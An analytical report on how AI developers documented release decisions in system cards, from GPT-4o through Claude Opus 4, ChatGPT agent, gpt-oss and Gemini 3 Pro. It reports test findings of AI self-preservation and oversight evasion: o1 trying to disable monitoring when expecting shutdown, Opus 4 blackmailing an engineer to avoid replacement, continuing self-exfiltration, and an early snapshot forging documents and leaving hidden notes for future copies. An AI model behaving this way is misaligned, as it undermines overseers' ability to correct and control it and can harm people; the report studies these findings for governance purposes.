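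The PDF and web versions of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) have the same date but different figures, so there is some doubt about which figures are the record. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio according to the PDF, but 99% and 100% according to the web version.

Some of the evidence in the GPT-4o card came too late to have supported the May launch. METR, which tests whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, did their work after OpenAI had released the text version. Other outside testers continued until late June. The late timing is less of a problem because OpenAI had held back the voice features, which were the main subject of the later testing. METR found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4, and Apollo thought catastrophic scheming unlikely. Those results are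 reasons to keep GPT-4o on the market.

### The compressed tests

In July 2024, after GPT-4o's launch but before its system card came out, the Washington Post published a report on the model's testing. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new preparedness tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The testers did the work in a single week, despite complaints from employees.

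OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". This person had raised the problem in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, and they had agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team also practised the tests for several weeks and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

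The two accounts agree on the facts and differ over whether a week was enough. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the report is weak evidence that the scores were wrong. It is better evidence of how the release was decided, since the leaders had fixed a date and the tests had to fit in before it. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had run evaluations throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". That is compatible with the newspaper's account, but readers could not tell from it that the sweep took a week or that the advisory group was short of time.

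The fallback answers the fifth question because it includes both an alternative that OpenAI had considered and the condition for choosing it. It also reflects well on the company. The public learned of it from an anonymous employee who was defending OpenAI to a newspaper.

### o1, December 2024

o1 is a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024, and published the card for the full model on December 5. In it, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "classified the o1 pre-mitigation model as overall medium risk". The group was now classifying, where in the GPT-4o card it had recommended a classification. The o1 card still has no statement about who approved the release.

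o1's medium score came partly from persuasion and partly from weapons. The model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which almost exactly matches the framework's wording for a medium score. OpenAI gave o1 the same scores with and without its safeguards, "to err on the side of caution". The inference is easy to follow here, provided the scores describe the model that OpenAI released.

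They describe a slightly earlier one. In the PDF, OpenAI called the model that it had tested "near-final". On its website, OpenAI (2024) gave a fuller account:

| Work reported in the card | Version of o1 |
|---|---|
| Refusals, resistance to attacks, false claims, bias | The version released on December 5 |
| Preparedness tests, which determine the risk scores | A near-final version |
| Outside red teaming | A near-final version |

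METR's tests are a separate case, since the PDF describes them as tests of "an earlier checkpoint". The released version had the ordinary safety tests, but the scores used for the deployment rule came from a different version. OpenAI explained that the base model had not changed and that the later training had mainly improved how well o1 followed instructions and formats. It had therefore "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable". In 2023, OpenAI gave no reason for relying on ARC's tests of early GPT-4. The explanation for o1 is missing from the PDF that OpenAI published on December 5.

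On college-level hacking challenges, the near-final o1 succeeded 13% of the time and the older o1-preview 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and it then improved instruction following in o1 before release. The released model might well have done better than the 13% in the card. Its cybersecurity risk rating would probably still have been low, because o1-preview was also rated low with the better results. Readers have to combine the two versions of the card to work this out.

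Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the tests in the card were largely not run on o1. He also thought many of the preparedness scores were too low to be believable, even for an earlier version. He found METR's results more worrying and presumed they came from the final model, but METR had also tested an early version.

Mowshowitz's second complaint is more serious, and OpenAI conceded part of it. It wrote in the card that its preparedness tests gave "a lower bound for potential risks", since better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. To show that a model is under a threshold, a developer needs an upper bound. In METR's tests, for example, o1 seemed weaker than a model already on the market when METR used a simple set-up. After METR adapted the set-up, o1 did about as well as people given two hours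 per task, and METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such as failing to use the tools correctly.

OpenAI was more careful with its next reasoning model, o3-mini. It ran every evaluation on the launched version except the red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants, and the *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025) lists those exceptions.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

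The "Release Decision Process" section of Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* explains how the company decided the model's AI Safety Level (ASL). The Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote a report on its capabilities, which the Alignment Stress Testing team then criticized. Because the first results were hard to interpret, the two teams went through several more rounds of analysis and criticism. Then "the RSO and CEO made the ultimate determination on the model's ASL". The RSO is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

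This is the best answer to the second question in any of the four cards, since it identifies two officeholders and separates them from the people who ran the tests. But it says only that they determined the safety level. Anthropic wrote that it had "concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is released under the ASL-2 standard", and that a final release decision required verification that the right safeguards were in place. It did not say who verified the safeguards or who then approved the release, though the same two people may have done both. The section also mentions criticisms, but doesn't record what they were or how the red team answered them. Readers of the FDA's file on eteplirsen, by contrast, can follow the argument.

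Anthropic handled differences between model versions more carefully than OpenAI had with o1. It tested six snapshots, including two trained only to be helpful, and gave the decision-makers the highest score any snapshot achieved in each area. It did not repeat its human-participant trials on the final model, but checked that the final model's automated scores were in the same range as those of the snapshot used in the trials.

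Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds, but it also reported evidence pointing the other way. The model had improved in every area, and participants in some trials did better with its help on tasks chosen to stand in for weapons work. In response, Anthropic sped up work on extra safeguards. It predicted "a substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3, and activated ASL-3 three months later with Claude Opus 4.

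The card gives its fullest account of a smaller decision, whether to let users see the model's reasoning. Anthropic gave reasons in favour, such as helping users judge an answer and helping researchers study the model, and a reason against, that visible reasoning might make the safeguards easier to break. It announced its choice and said that research and user feedback might change it for later models. OpenAI had given a similar account of its decision about describing faces in the GPT-4V card.

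### What a threshold leaves out

A threshold can stop a release, but staying below it isn't a reason to release, and it covers only the risks it was written for. In early testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI saw users speak to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, for instance "This is our last day together." OpenAI discussed emotional reliance at some length and said it intended to study the issue further. Its framework had no score for this risk, so no finding about it could have affected whether the rule allowed release.

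The o1 card contains two more examples. In a public contest to break the safeguards, 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed this to o1's longer and more detailed answers, but it had no rule about how much worse a new model could be than the old one. Apollo also tested o1 in artificial situations, giving it strong instructions to pursue a goal and information showing that its developers wanted something else. In 5% of tests where o1 was led to expect a shutdown, it tried to disable the system monitoring it. Apollo thought o1 was too limited to cause a catastrophe this way. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for the ability to escape human control, but it calls for evidence about a model's inclination to do dangerous things only at the critical level.

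Benefits are missing too. OpenAI's rule permits the release of any model rated medium or below, whether or not it is useful, so a card can follow the rule without mentioning benefits. Google DeepMind did say in 2024 that balancing risk against "access and innovation" was paramount, as Semafor reported. In an update to its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its assessments. Judging whether a risk is acceptable is separate from judging whether a model has crossed a capability level, and a record of that judgement would have to explain why the remaining risk was worth taking.

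A threshold also does not determine when a developer releases a model that has passed, which may be the next day or a year later. For example, OpenAI could not have used its framework to decide whether to delay GPT-4 by six months, an option its forecasters had considered, because a model with low scores passes with or without a delay.

Competition is the most likely reason to hurry a release, and Anthropic addressed it in the first RSP. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make it acceptable for its own model to pose one. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. But competition can also affect when a company releases a model that is under every threshold, and the footnote does not cover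 that. Anthropic did not mention competitors in the release-decision section of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. By the third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commitments related to competitors had a separate appendix.

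## May 2025: the Claude Opus 4 card and its section on the release decision

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers both models in 124 pages. Thirty of those pages cover alignment, meaning whether Opus 4 behaves as its developers intend, and 22 cover whether the model might have a welfare of its own. The section "Release decision process" takes up three pages, 9 to 11.

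Anthropic has edited the card twice since launch, and a changelog on the second page lists the edits, including corrected figures for one coding test. OpenAI also changed the GPT-4 card but published no list of its changes.

### From the tests to the safety level

Anthropic followed the procedure in the second version of the RSP, which was in force from October 2024 to February 2026, and took largely the same steps as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its staff tested several snapshots of each model (copies saved at different points in training) and the final release candidates, then compiled all the scores. Some snapshots did best on weapons tests and others on hacking or independent work, so the combined results could make a model look more capable than any single version was. The Frontier Red Team then wrote its capability report, the Alignment Stress Testing team critiqued it, and the Responsible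 Scaling Officer and the CEO determined each model's safety level. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results.

The capability report also went to Anthropic's board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about changes to the RSP. In the card, Anthropic described the whole process as "overseen by" the officer, the CEO, the board and the trust. The RSP gave the board and the trust a smaller role than this suggests. Anthropic had to share a decision to deploy with both bodies "before moving forward", along with the reports and the feedback on them, but it did not need their approval. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, by contrast, the board could reverse a decision. Anthropic did not report in the release section whether its board or the trust had asked any questions.

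### Why Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards

Anthropic divided its tests into two types. A low score on a "rule-out" test shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. A "rule-in" test is meant to prove that the model has the ability. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. A model can therefore score too high for Anthropic to rule the ability out, even though no test has shown that the model has it.

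The threshold for ASL-3 safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed this threshold but said it "cannot clearly rule out" the risk. It therefore released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". This was the first of several such classifications in the industry. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had improved too little to need these safeguards and kept it at ASL-2.

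OpenAI had placed o1 under a threshold using tests that gave only a lower bound on the danger. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, allowed a model to stay at ASL-2 only if Anthropic could make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" that threshold.

The RSP required Anthropic to use the higher standard of safeguards because, by the card's account, the company had failed to rule out the threshold. Anthropic could still choose whether to release the model. In the launch announcement, it described its choice as one that the RSP "allows". This is true, since a company may always use a higher standard than it is sure it needs, but the description leaves out the requirement.

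### The bioweapons trial and the other biology tests

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms and formed groups of eight to ten. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

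The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The Sonnet 4 group's average was 1.70 times the control group's, and the Opus 4 group's was 2.53 times. The comparable figure for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 1.53. Every participant made at least one critical error, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

Anthropic's analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times the control group's score. Opus 4 was under that limit, so the rule alone would have cleared it on this test, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. The size of the trial supports that judgement, because it left both groups' scores uncertain. The Opus 4 group scored 63%, with a margin of 13 points either way, and the limit works out at 70%. The control group's score was just as uncertain.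 If its true average were 20% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have been over the limit, at about 3.2 times the control score.

Anthropic had also set an upper threshold, above which it would expect significant additional risk, at five times the control score or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. With a control score of 25%, the first criterion required a score of 125%. The second required 105%, if "raw uplift" means the gap between the groups. Assuming that 100% was a perfect plan, no model could have met either criterion, so the trial could support a finding of lower risk but could not have shown that Opus 4 exceeded the upper threshold.

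The other biology tests for ASL-3 gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1, up to five attempts | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, up to five attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
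| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing virus DNA that gets past suppliers' checks | A usable design that passes several checks | Not reached | Not reached |
| Laboratory skills, four tests | Human level on all four | Three of four | Approaching human level |

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps toward a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

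On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had set for ruling in ASL-3. Anthropic wrote that the model's performance on the two tasks "increases our level of concern", but did not explain why the first score was not enough to rule in ASL-3. It may have required a model to pass both tasks. The missing explanation matters little for Opus 4, because Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

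Sonnet 4's scores on both virology tasks fell between 50% and 80%, a range that called for more evaluation under Anthropic's own scheme. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", but to keep a model at ASL-2 it had to rule the ability out. The planning trial had used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the released one. Anthropic planned more tests and did not expect them to change its conclusion. Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 was similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4 did support that conclusion. Still, the case for the safeguards on Opus 4 is easier to follow than the case for omitting them on Sonnet 4, and a mistake about Sonnet 4 would have been more dangerous.

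Readers cannot check everything in the card, because Anthropic withheld some CBRN thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, though it gave the full assessment to its outside testing partners. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, not Anthropic, ran the nuclear tests. It shared only high-level results with the company, which does not publish them.

### The activation report

In the card, Anthropic wrote that the test results "led to our precautionary decision". But according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the new safeguards that Anthropic also published on launch day, the company had already decided soon after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February to put stronger protections on its next top model, "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before the policy might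 require them, and expected to need practice in running them.

Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have planned ahead and then found that the tests supported the plan. But they give the tests different weight. If the company had already chosen ASL-3, the results for Opus 4 mainly confirmed the choice and showed that the model did not need ASL-4. Someone who read only the card would think the biology results were the basis for a decision that Anthropic had largely made before it had them. The earlier decision reflects well on the company, so it is surprising that the section on the release decision leaves it out.

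Anthropic's activation report also described what ASL-3 involved. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users typed and what Opus 4 wrote, and blocked dangerous material as it appeared. At launch they covered only biological weapons. They were meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's safeguards on question after question. Before the launch, outside hackers working for rewards had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic wrote that it had learned to fix them.

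ASL-3 also covers protection against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls. One required a second employee to approve any access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that files as large as the weights would take a long time to copy out. Anthropic had expected in its policy that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security, and it reported 5.2%.

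This report lists each requirement of the ASL-3 standard beside the measures meant to satisfy it and states Anthropic's belief that the measures were sufficient, an approach that would suit any decision record. Anthropic separately published a longer report on the deployment safeguards, which sets out the plan for meeting the misuse half of the standard. The card has no comparable argument about either half.

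### Changes to the policy before the launch

On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard, which Opus 4 was about to need. The standard had always required protecting the weights against theft by employees, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version of the RSP widened this exception to all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

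Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It argued that an amateur would be more likely to get help with a weapon through a universal jailbreak, which could open the model to many people, than through a stolen copy. It added that only relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights.

That is a reasonable argument about weapons, but the excluded employees are the people best placed to take the weights. The standard still covers criminals outside the company, who often break in by hijacking an employee's account. Anthropic also did not publish how many employees the exclusion covers, so the public cannot judge whether the revision was minor.

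The timing also leaves open whether Anthropic complied with its own policy. The policy required Anthropic to apply ASL-3, or temporary measures that gave the same assurance, once it could not rule out the threshold. If it reached that point before May 14, the older and stricter standard applied until that date. Anthropic may have met that standard or used temporary measures, but readers cannot tell because the release section does not date the determination. Anthropic also did not mention the revision in that section. In the activation report, it listed sophisticated insiders as out of scope without adding that it had introduced this exclusion a week earlier.

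Anthropic had also dropped an older promise, made in its first RSP, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had released an ASL-3 model without doing so. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. By May 2025 the RSP did describe the abilities that would call for more than ASL-3, such as substantially helping a state's weapons programme, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 for them. But it had not listed the safeguards that a model with those abilities would need. In March 2025, Anthropic had noted in the policy's changelog that it would no longer commit to defining the tests for each level in advance, so the change was public, though easy to miss.

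### The critique and the release

The Alignment Stress Testing team's critique, which Anthropic did not publish, is the document most like Ellis Unger's memorandum on eteplirsen, because the team had not written the capability report it was reviewing. The card states that the team gave feedback, but not whether the team thought the report overstated the risks, understated them or got them about right. The policy only required Anthropic to publish summaries of its reports, so the omission did not violate it.

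Secrecy about weapons explains only part of this, since Anthropic published a review by the same team five months later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that Opus 4 might itself act to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic released it with reviews by the stress-testing team and METR. Both reviews accepted the overall conclusion but criticized parts of the evidence and argument. Anthropic (2025) also mentioned an earlier stress-testing report on the evidence that Opus 4 was below the next threshold for autonomy. Anthropic gave that report to METR but did not publish it.

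Anthropic opened the section by promising to detail how it "made the decision to deploy" the two models, but every step leads to a safety level. As in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, the procedure does not cover the decision to release. The section only repeats the earlier card's requirement to verify the safeguards before release.

Under the policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer also "decide any deployment-related issues", and the capability report must include recommendations about deployment. A reader with both documents can infer that these two people approved the release and that the red team had made some recommendation, but the card doesn't confirm either inference.

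### The alignment findings

This was the first card in which Anthropic published a broad alignment assessment, and much of the public attention went to one experiment. Anthropic set up Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Opus 4's values.

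Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, Opus 4 strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% rate is therefore useful for comparing Opus 4 with earlier models, which resorted to blackmail less often in the same scenario, but it does not estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

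Other findings received less attention but were arguably closer to real use. Early snapshots of the model followed harmful instructions from whoever had set them up, and in simulations they helped plan terrorist attacks and tried to buy nuclear material. Anthropic investigated and found that it had left the one dataset dealing with such instructions out of training. It restored the data, made several other changes and reported that the final model was about as cautious as its predecessors. Opus 4 also usually carried on when it believed that it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's control. Anthropic started working on this problem very late in training, so the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model", and the company relied on its security to prevent a real escape.

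Anthropic concluded that these concerns did not "constitute a major new risk". Opus 4 seemed to have no consistent hidden goals, usually preferred safe behaviour and was bad at doing harm covertly. Overall, the company judged the model about as likely to misbehave as its predecessors, because improvements such as less cheating on coding tests offset the areas where it was worse. It added that a more capable model with more powerful tools might still carry more risk.

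These grounds are fairly detailed, but they include no rule for when an alignment finding would delay the launch. Anthropic had written down in advance how much help with a bioweapon would be too much, but it had set no such limit for the rate of blackmail or any other alignment finding. Its policy required a written case on misalignment only once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

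Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was below that threshold, partly because every researcher it surveyed agreed. Under the policy, Anthropic could also have ruled out the threshold by showing that the model could not yet do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour programming tasks. But on one of the two tests of this ability, Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%), above Anthropic's limit of 20%. Anthropic then said that the test was no longer valid for ruling anything out and turned to harder tests.

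In the pilot report that October, which was practice for the written case, Bowman and colleagues put the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible". The model had by then been on sale for five months, and Anthropic noted that nothing under its policy depended on the report.

### Apollo Research's advice

Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research, which had earlier tested o1 for OpenAI, to look for deception and sabotage in an early snapshot of Opus 4. The card quotes Apollo's summary at length. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot had forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms, although Apollo thought none of these attempts would have worked in practice. Apollo did not believe the snapshot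 was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

The Claude Opus 4 card is the first in this series to include an outside tester's recommendation against release. Anthropic replied to it on the next page with four points.

- The findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in the same snapshot.
- The snapshot still had the severe problem with harmful instructions, which Anthropic believed explained most of the results, though not all.
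- Apollo's scenarios were artificial. Most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some used toy names such as "SocialMedia Co."
- The final model's behaviour in such scenarios was, Anthropic believed, now roughly in line with that of other models already in use.

Anthropic added that the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "highly concerning" despite the artificial settings. The card comes closest to the FDA's file in this exchange, because readers can see where the objection and the answer differ.

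Apollo had advised against deploying a version that Anthropic did not release, so Anthropic did not overrule advice about the final Opus 4. But it never obtained results for the final model on Apollo's tests. Anthropic's fourth point relies on its own tests of similar scenarios, and it did not explain why Apollo had not repeated its tests, which would have provided much stronger evidence. Anthropic also did not respond to the advice about internal use, which mattered separately because staff might work with a snapshot long before customers do.

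### How the card answers the seven questions

| Question | Answer in the card | What is elsewhere or missing |
|---|---|---|
| What did Anthropic decide? | To release Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 | The release section does not cover who gets access, or when |
| Who decided? | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO set the safety levels | The policy implies that they also approved the release |
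| Under which rule? | The RSP | The release section omits the revision of May 14, and no rule covers alignment |
| On what evidence? | Mainly the biology tests, most with a stated line | The activation report shows that the plan for ASL-3 came before the results |
| Against which alternatives? | None, apart from the lower safety level | Delay, or a smaller release |
| Over which objections? | Apollo's, with a reply | The stress-testing team's critique |
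| What would reopen the decision? | Anthropic promised to keep monitoring and testing | The announcement and the policy contain specific conditions |

Anthropic set two conditions for revisiting the decision. It wrote in the announcement that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed Opus 4 to be below the weapons threshold. In its policy, it committed to withdrawing a model that needed ASL-3, and replacing it with a weaker one, if it could provide neither those safeguards nor an adequate temporary substitute. Both conditions concern dangerous abilities and the protections against them. For the behaviour that had worried Apollo, Anthropic promised in the card only to "continue to track these issues closely", so if Opus 4 had blackmailed a real person after the launch, no published rule would have determined whether it stayed on sale.

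## July 2025 to February 2026: precautionary classifications and expert judgement

Two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that it had not shown to be necessary, OpenAI made a similar choice. On July 17, 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run programs and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* pointed out that the company had never done this before.

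Over the next seven months, OpenAI and Anthropic released several models in which their tests could neither confirm nor clearly rule out abilities above the companies' written thresholds. The companies kept those thresholds but relied increasingly on judgement to decide whether a model had crossed them.

### ChatGPT agent

A model reached OpenAI's High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it took "a precautionary approach" and classified the model as High. OpenAI could still launch the model, but its framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company added them.

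In May, Anthropic had written that it could not "clearly rule out" that Opus 4 was over its own threshold. Both phrases describe inconclusive evidence of a dangerous ability, but they have different consequences. Under Anthropic's policy, failing to rule out the threshold was enough to trigger the stricter safeguards. A lack of definitive evidence can't be a trigger, because it is equally true of harmless systems, such as a chess program.

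OpenAI therefore needed a further reason, which was that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High. It believed that several recent gains, each of which might look minor in isolation, could together carry a model over the threshold. Considering the gains together is sensible, because a developer that compares each model only with the last one could go for years without noticing how far it had come. But this doesn't explain why the total became large enough in July 2025 and not one model earlier.

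The test results would not have settled that. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It had the best score on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but that score was still below the experts' median of 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found it about level with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, except on tasks that rewarded gathering information from many sources. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts used a version without safeguards and thought it might reduce days of research to minutes, but they also found incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

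OpenAI justified the safeguards more fully than the classification. Near the end of the card, it listed the remaining risks and explained why it accepted each one, which it had not done for GPT-4. One risk was that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. OpenAI accepted this because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, it could ban users who sought dangerous material, and it expected to learn of publicly known jailbreaks and fix them.

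One of these reasons, that users were unlikely to assemble something dangerous from individually harmless answers, is weaker than it looks. OpenAI based it on a trial in which novices had been "unable to gain significant uplift". The novices, who had no background in biology, took hour-long quizzes about making anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. On abrin, they averaged 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed. Hour-long quizzes are also a poor test of what the attacker in OpenAI's own analysis could do, since that attacker would keep probing the model for weeks or months.

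The Safety Advisory Group recommended the High classification and judged the safeguards sufficient. It based the second judgement on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI described this part of the card as a public summary of that report. Readers cannot tell from the card who approved the launch. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to have the institute test the updated system, so the card does not include the institute's assessment of the fixes.

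The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High without waiting for definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a High model also required stronger protection against theft, and that OpenAI had not said whether it met that standard. In the card, OpenAI described access controls, monitoring and dedicated security teams, but did not compare them with any requirement.

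Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such comprehensive safeguards. The employee was clearly rejecting an alternative, and the statement would have fitted well in the system card.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, on August 7. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the sentence about lacking definitive evidence almost word for word, but applies it to gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's reason for the classification had changed, and it was now treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might be more capable.

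This was a reasonable plan, since keeping safeguards running is easier than introducing them in the middle of an update. But this reason concerns the company's preparations, and readers can learn little from it about the model being released. SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3, slightly weaker on some tests and slightly stronger on others, and OpenAI had placed o3 below High. A reader who saw only the shared sentence would assume that OpenAI had found the same warning signs in both models.

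OpenAI has added to this card since launch, as it did to the GPT-4 card. The hosted copy is dated August 7, 2025, but it reports how well users can control the model's written reasoning, measured with a method from a 2026 paper.

### gpt-oss, a release that OpenAI could not undo

Also in August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Once people have copies, OpenAI can't monitor what they do with them or ban anyone, and users can train the models further until the models stop refusing requests. Most of the safeguards around ChatGPT agent would therefore have been useless here. It also matters much less what would reopen the release decision, because OpenAI could stop offering the download but could not get the weights back.

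*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before others could, by fine-tuning it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges. The resulting versions scored below o3, which was below the High threshold in both areas. Compared with other downloadable models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not "substantially advance the frontier".

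The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) organizes this evidence around two questions that OpenAI asked before the release: whether someone could fine-tune the model to reach High, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High. On most biology tests, other open models already scored as well or nearly as well.

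The second question makes the acceptable risk depend on what other developers have already released. Anthropic had rejected such reasoning for catastrophic risks in its first RSP. OpenAI also based the release on the finding that gpt-oss was below High.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". Few sentences in this series connect a test to a release so directly. "Contributed" implies other reasons, which the sentence doesn't give.

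The main weakness is that the fine-tuning shows only what OpenAI's staff could achieve in the summer of 2025, and someone with better methods can try again later on the same weights. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had just described its recent models as on the cusp of High and was about to treat a model much like o3 as High. Yet it left gpt-oss, the model it could not recall, below High. OpenAI could fairly answer that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 and that the precaution for GPT-5 concerned later updates to GPT-5, but readers have to piece that answer together from separate documents.

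OpenAI handled criticism better in this card than in most. Outside experts reviewed the fine-tuning method before the release, and the card lists which of their recommendations OpenAI adopted and which urgent ones it did not. This comes close to a record of objections, because readers can see specific criticisms and what OpenAI did about them. However, the reviewers were advising on how to test the model, so readers can't infer from their recommendations whether they thought OpenAI should release it.

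### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025

Google published two documents about the safety of Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model at the end of 2025. According to the model card, Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels. Readers can't check that conclusion from the card alone, because the reasoning is in a separate Frontier Safety Framework report, which covers each risk area in turn. OpenAI, by contrast, had published only a summary of its Safeguards Report for ChatGPT agent.

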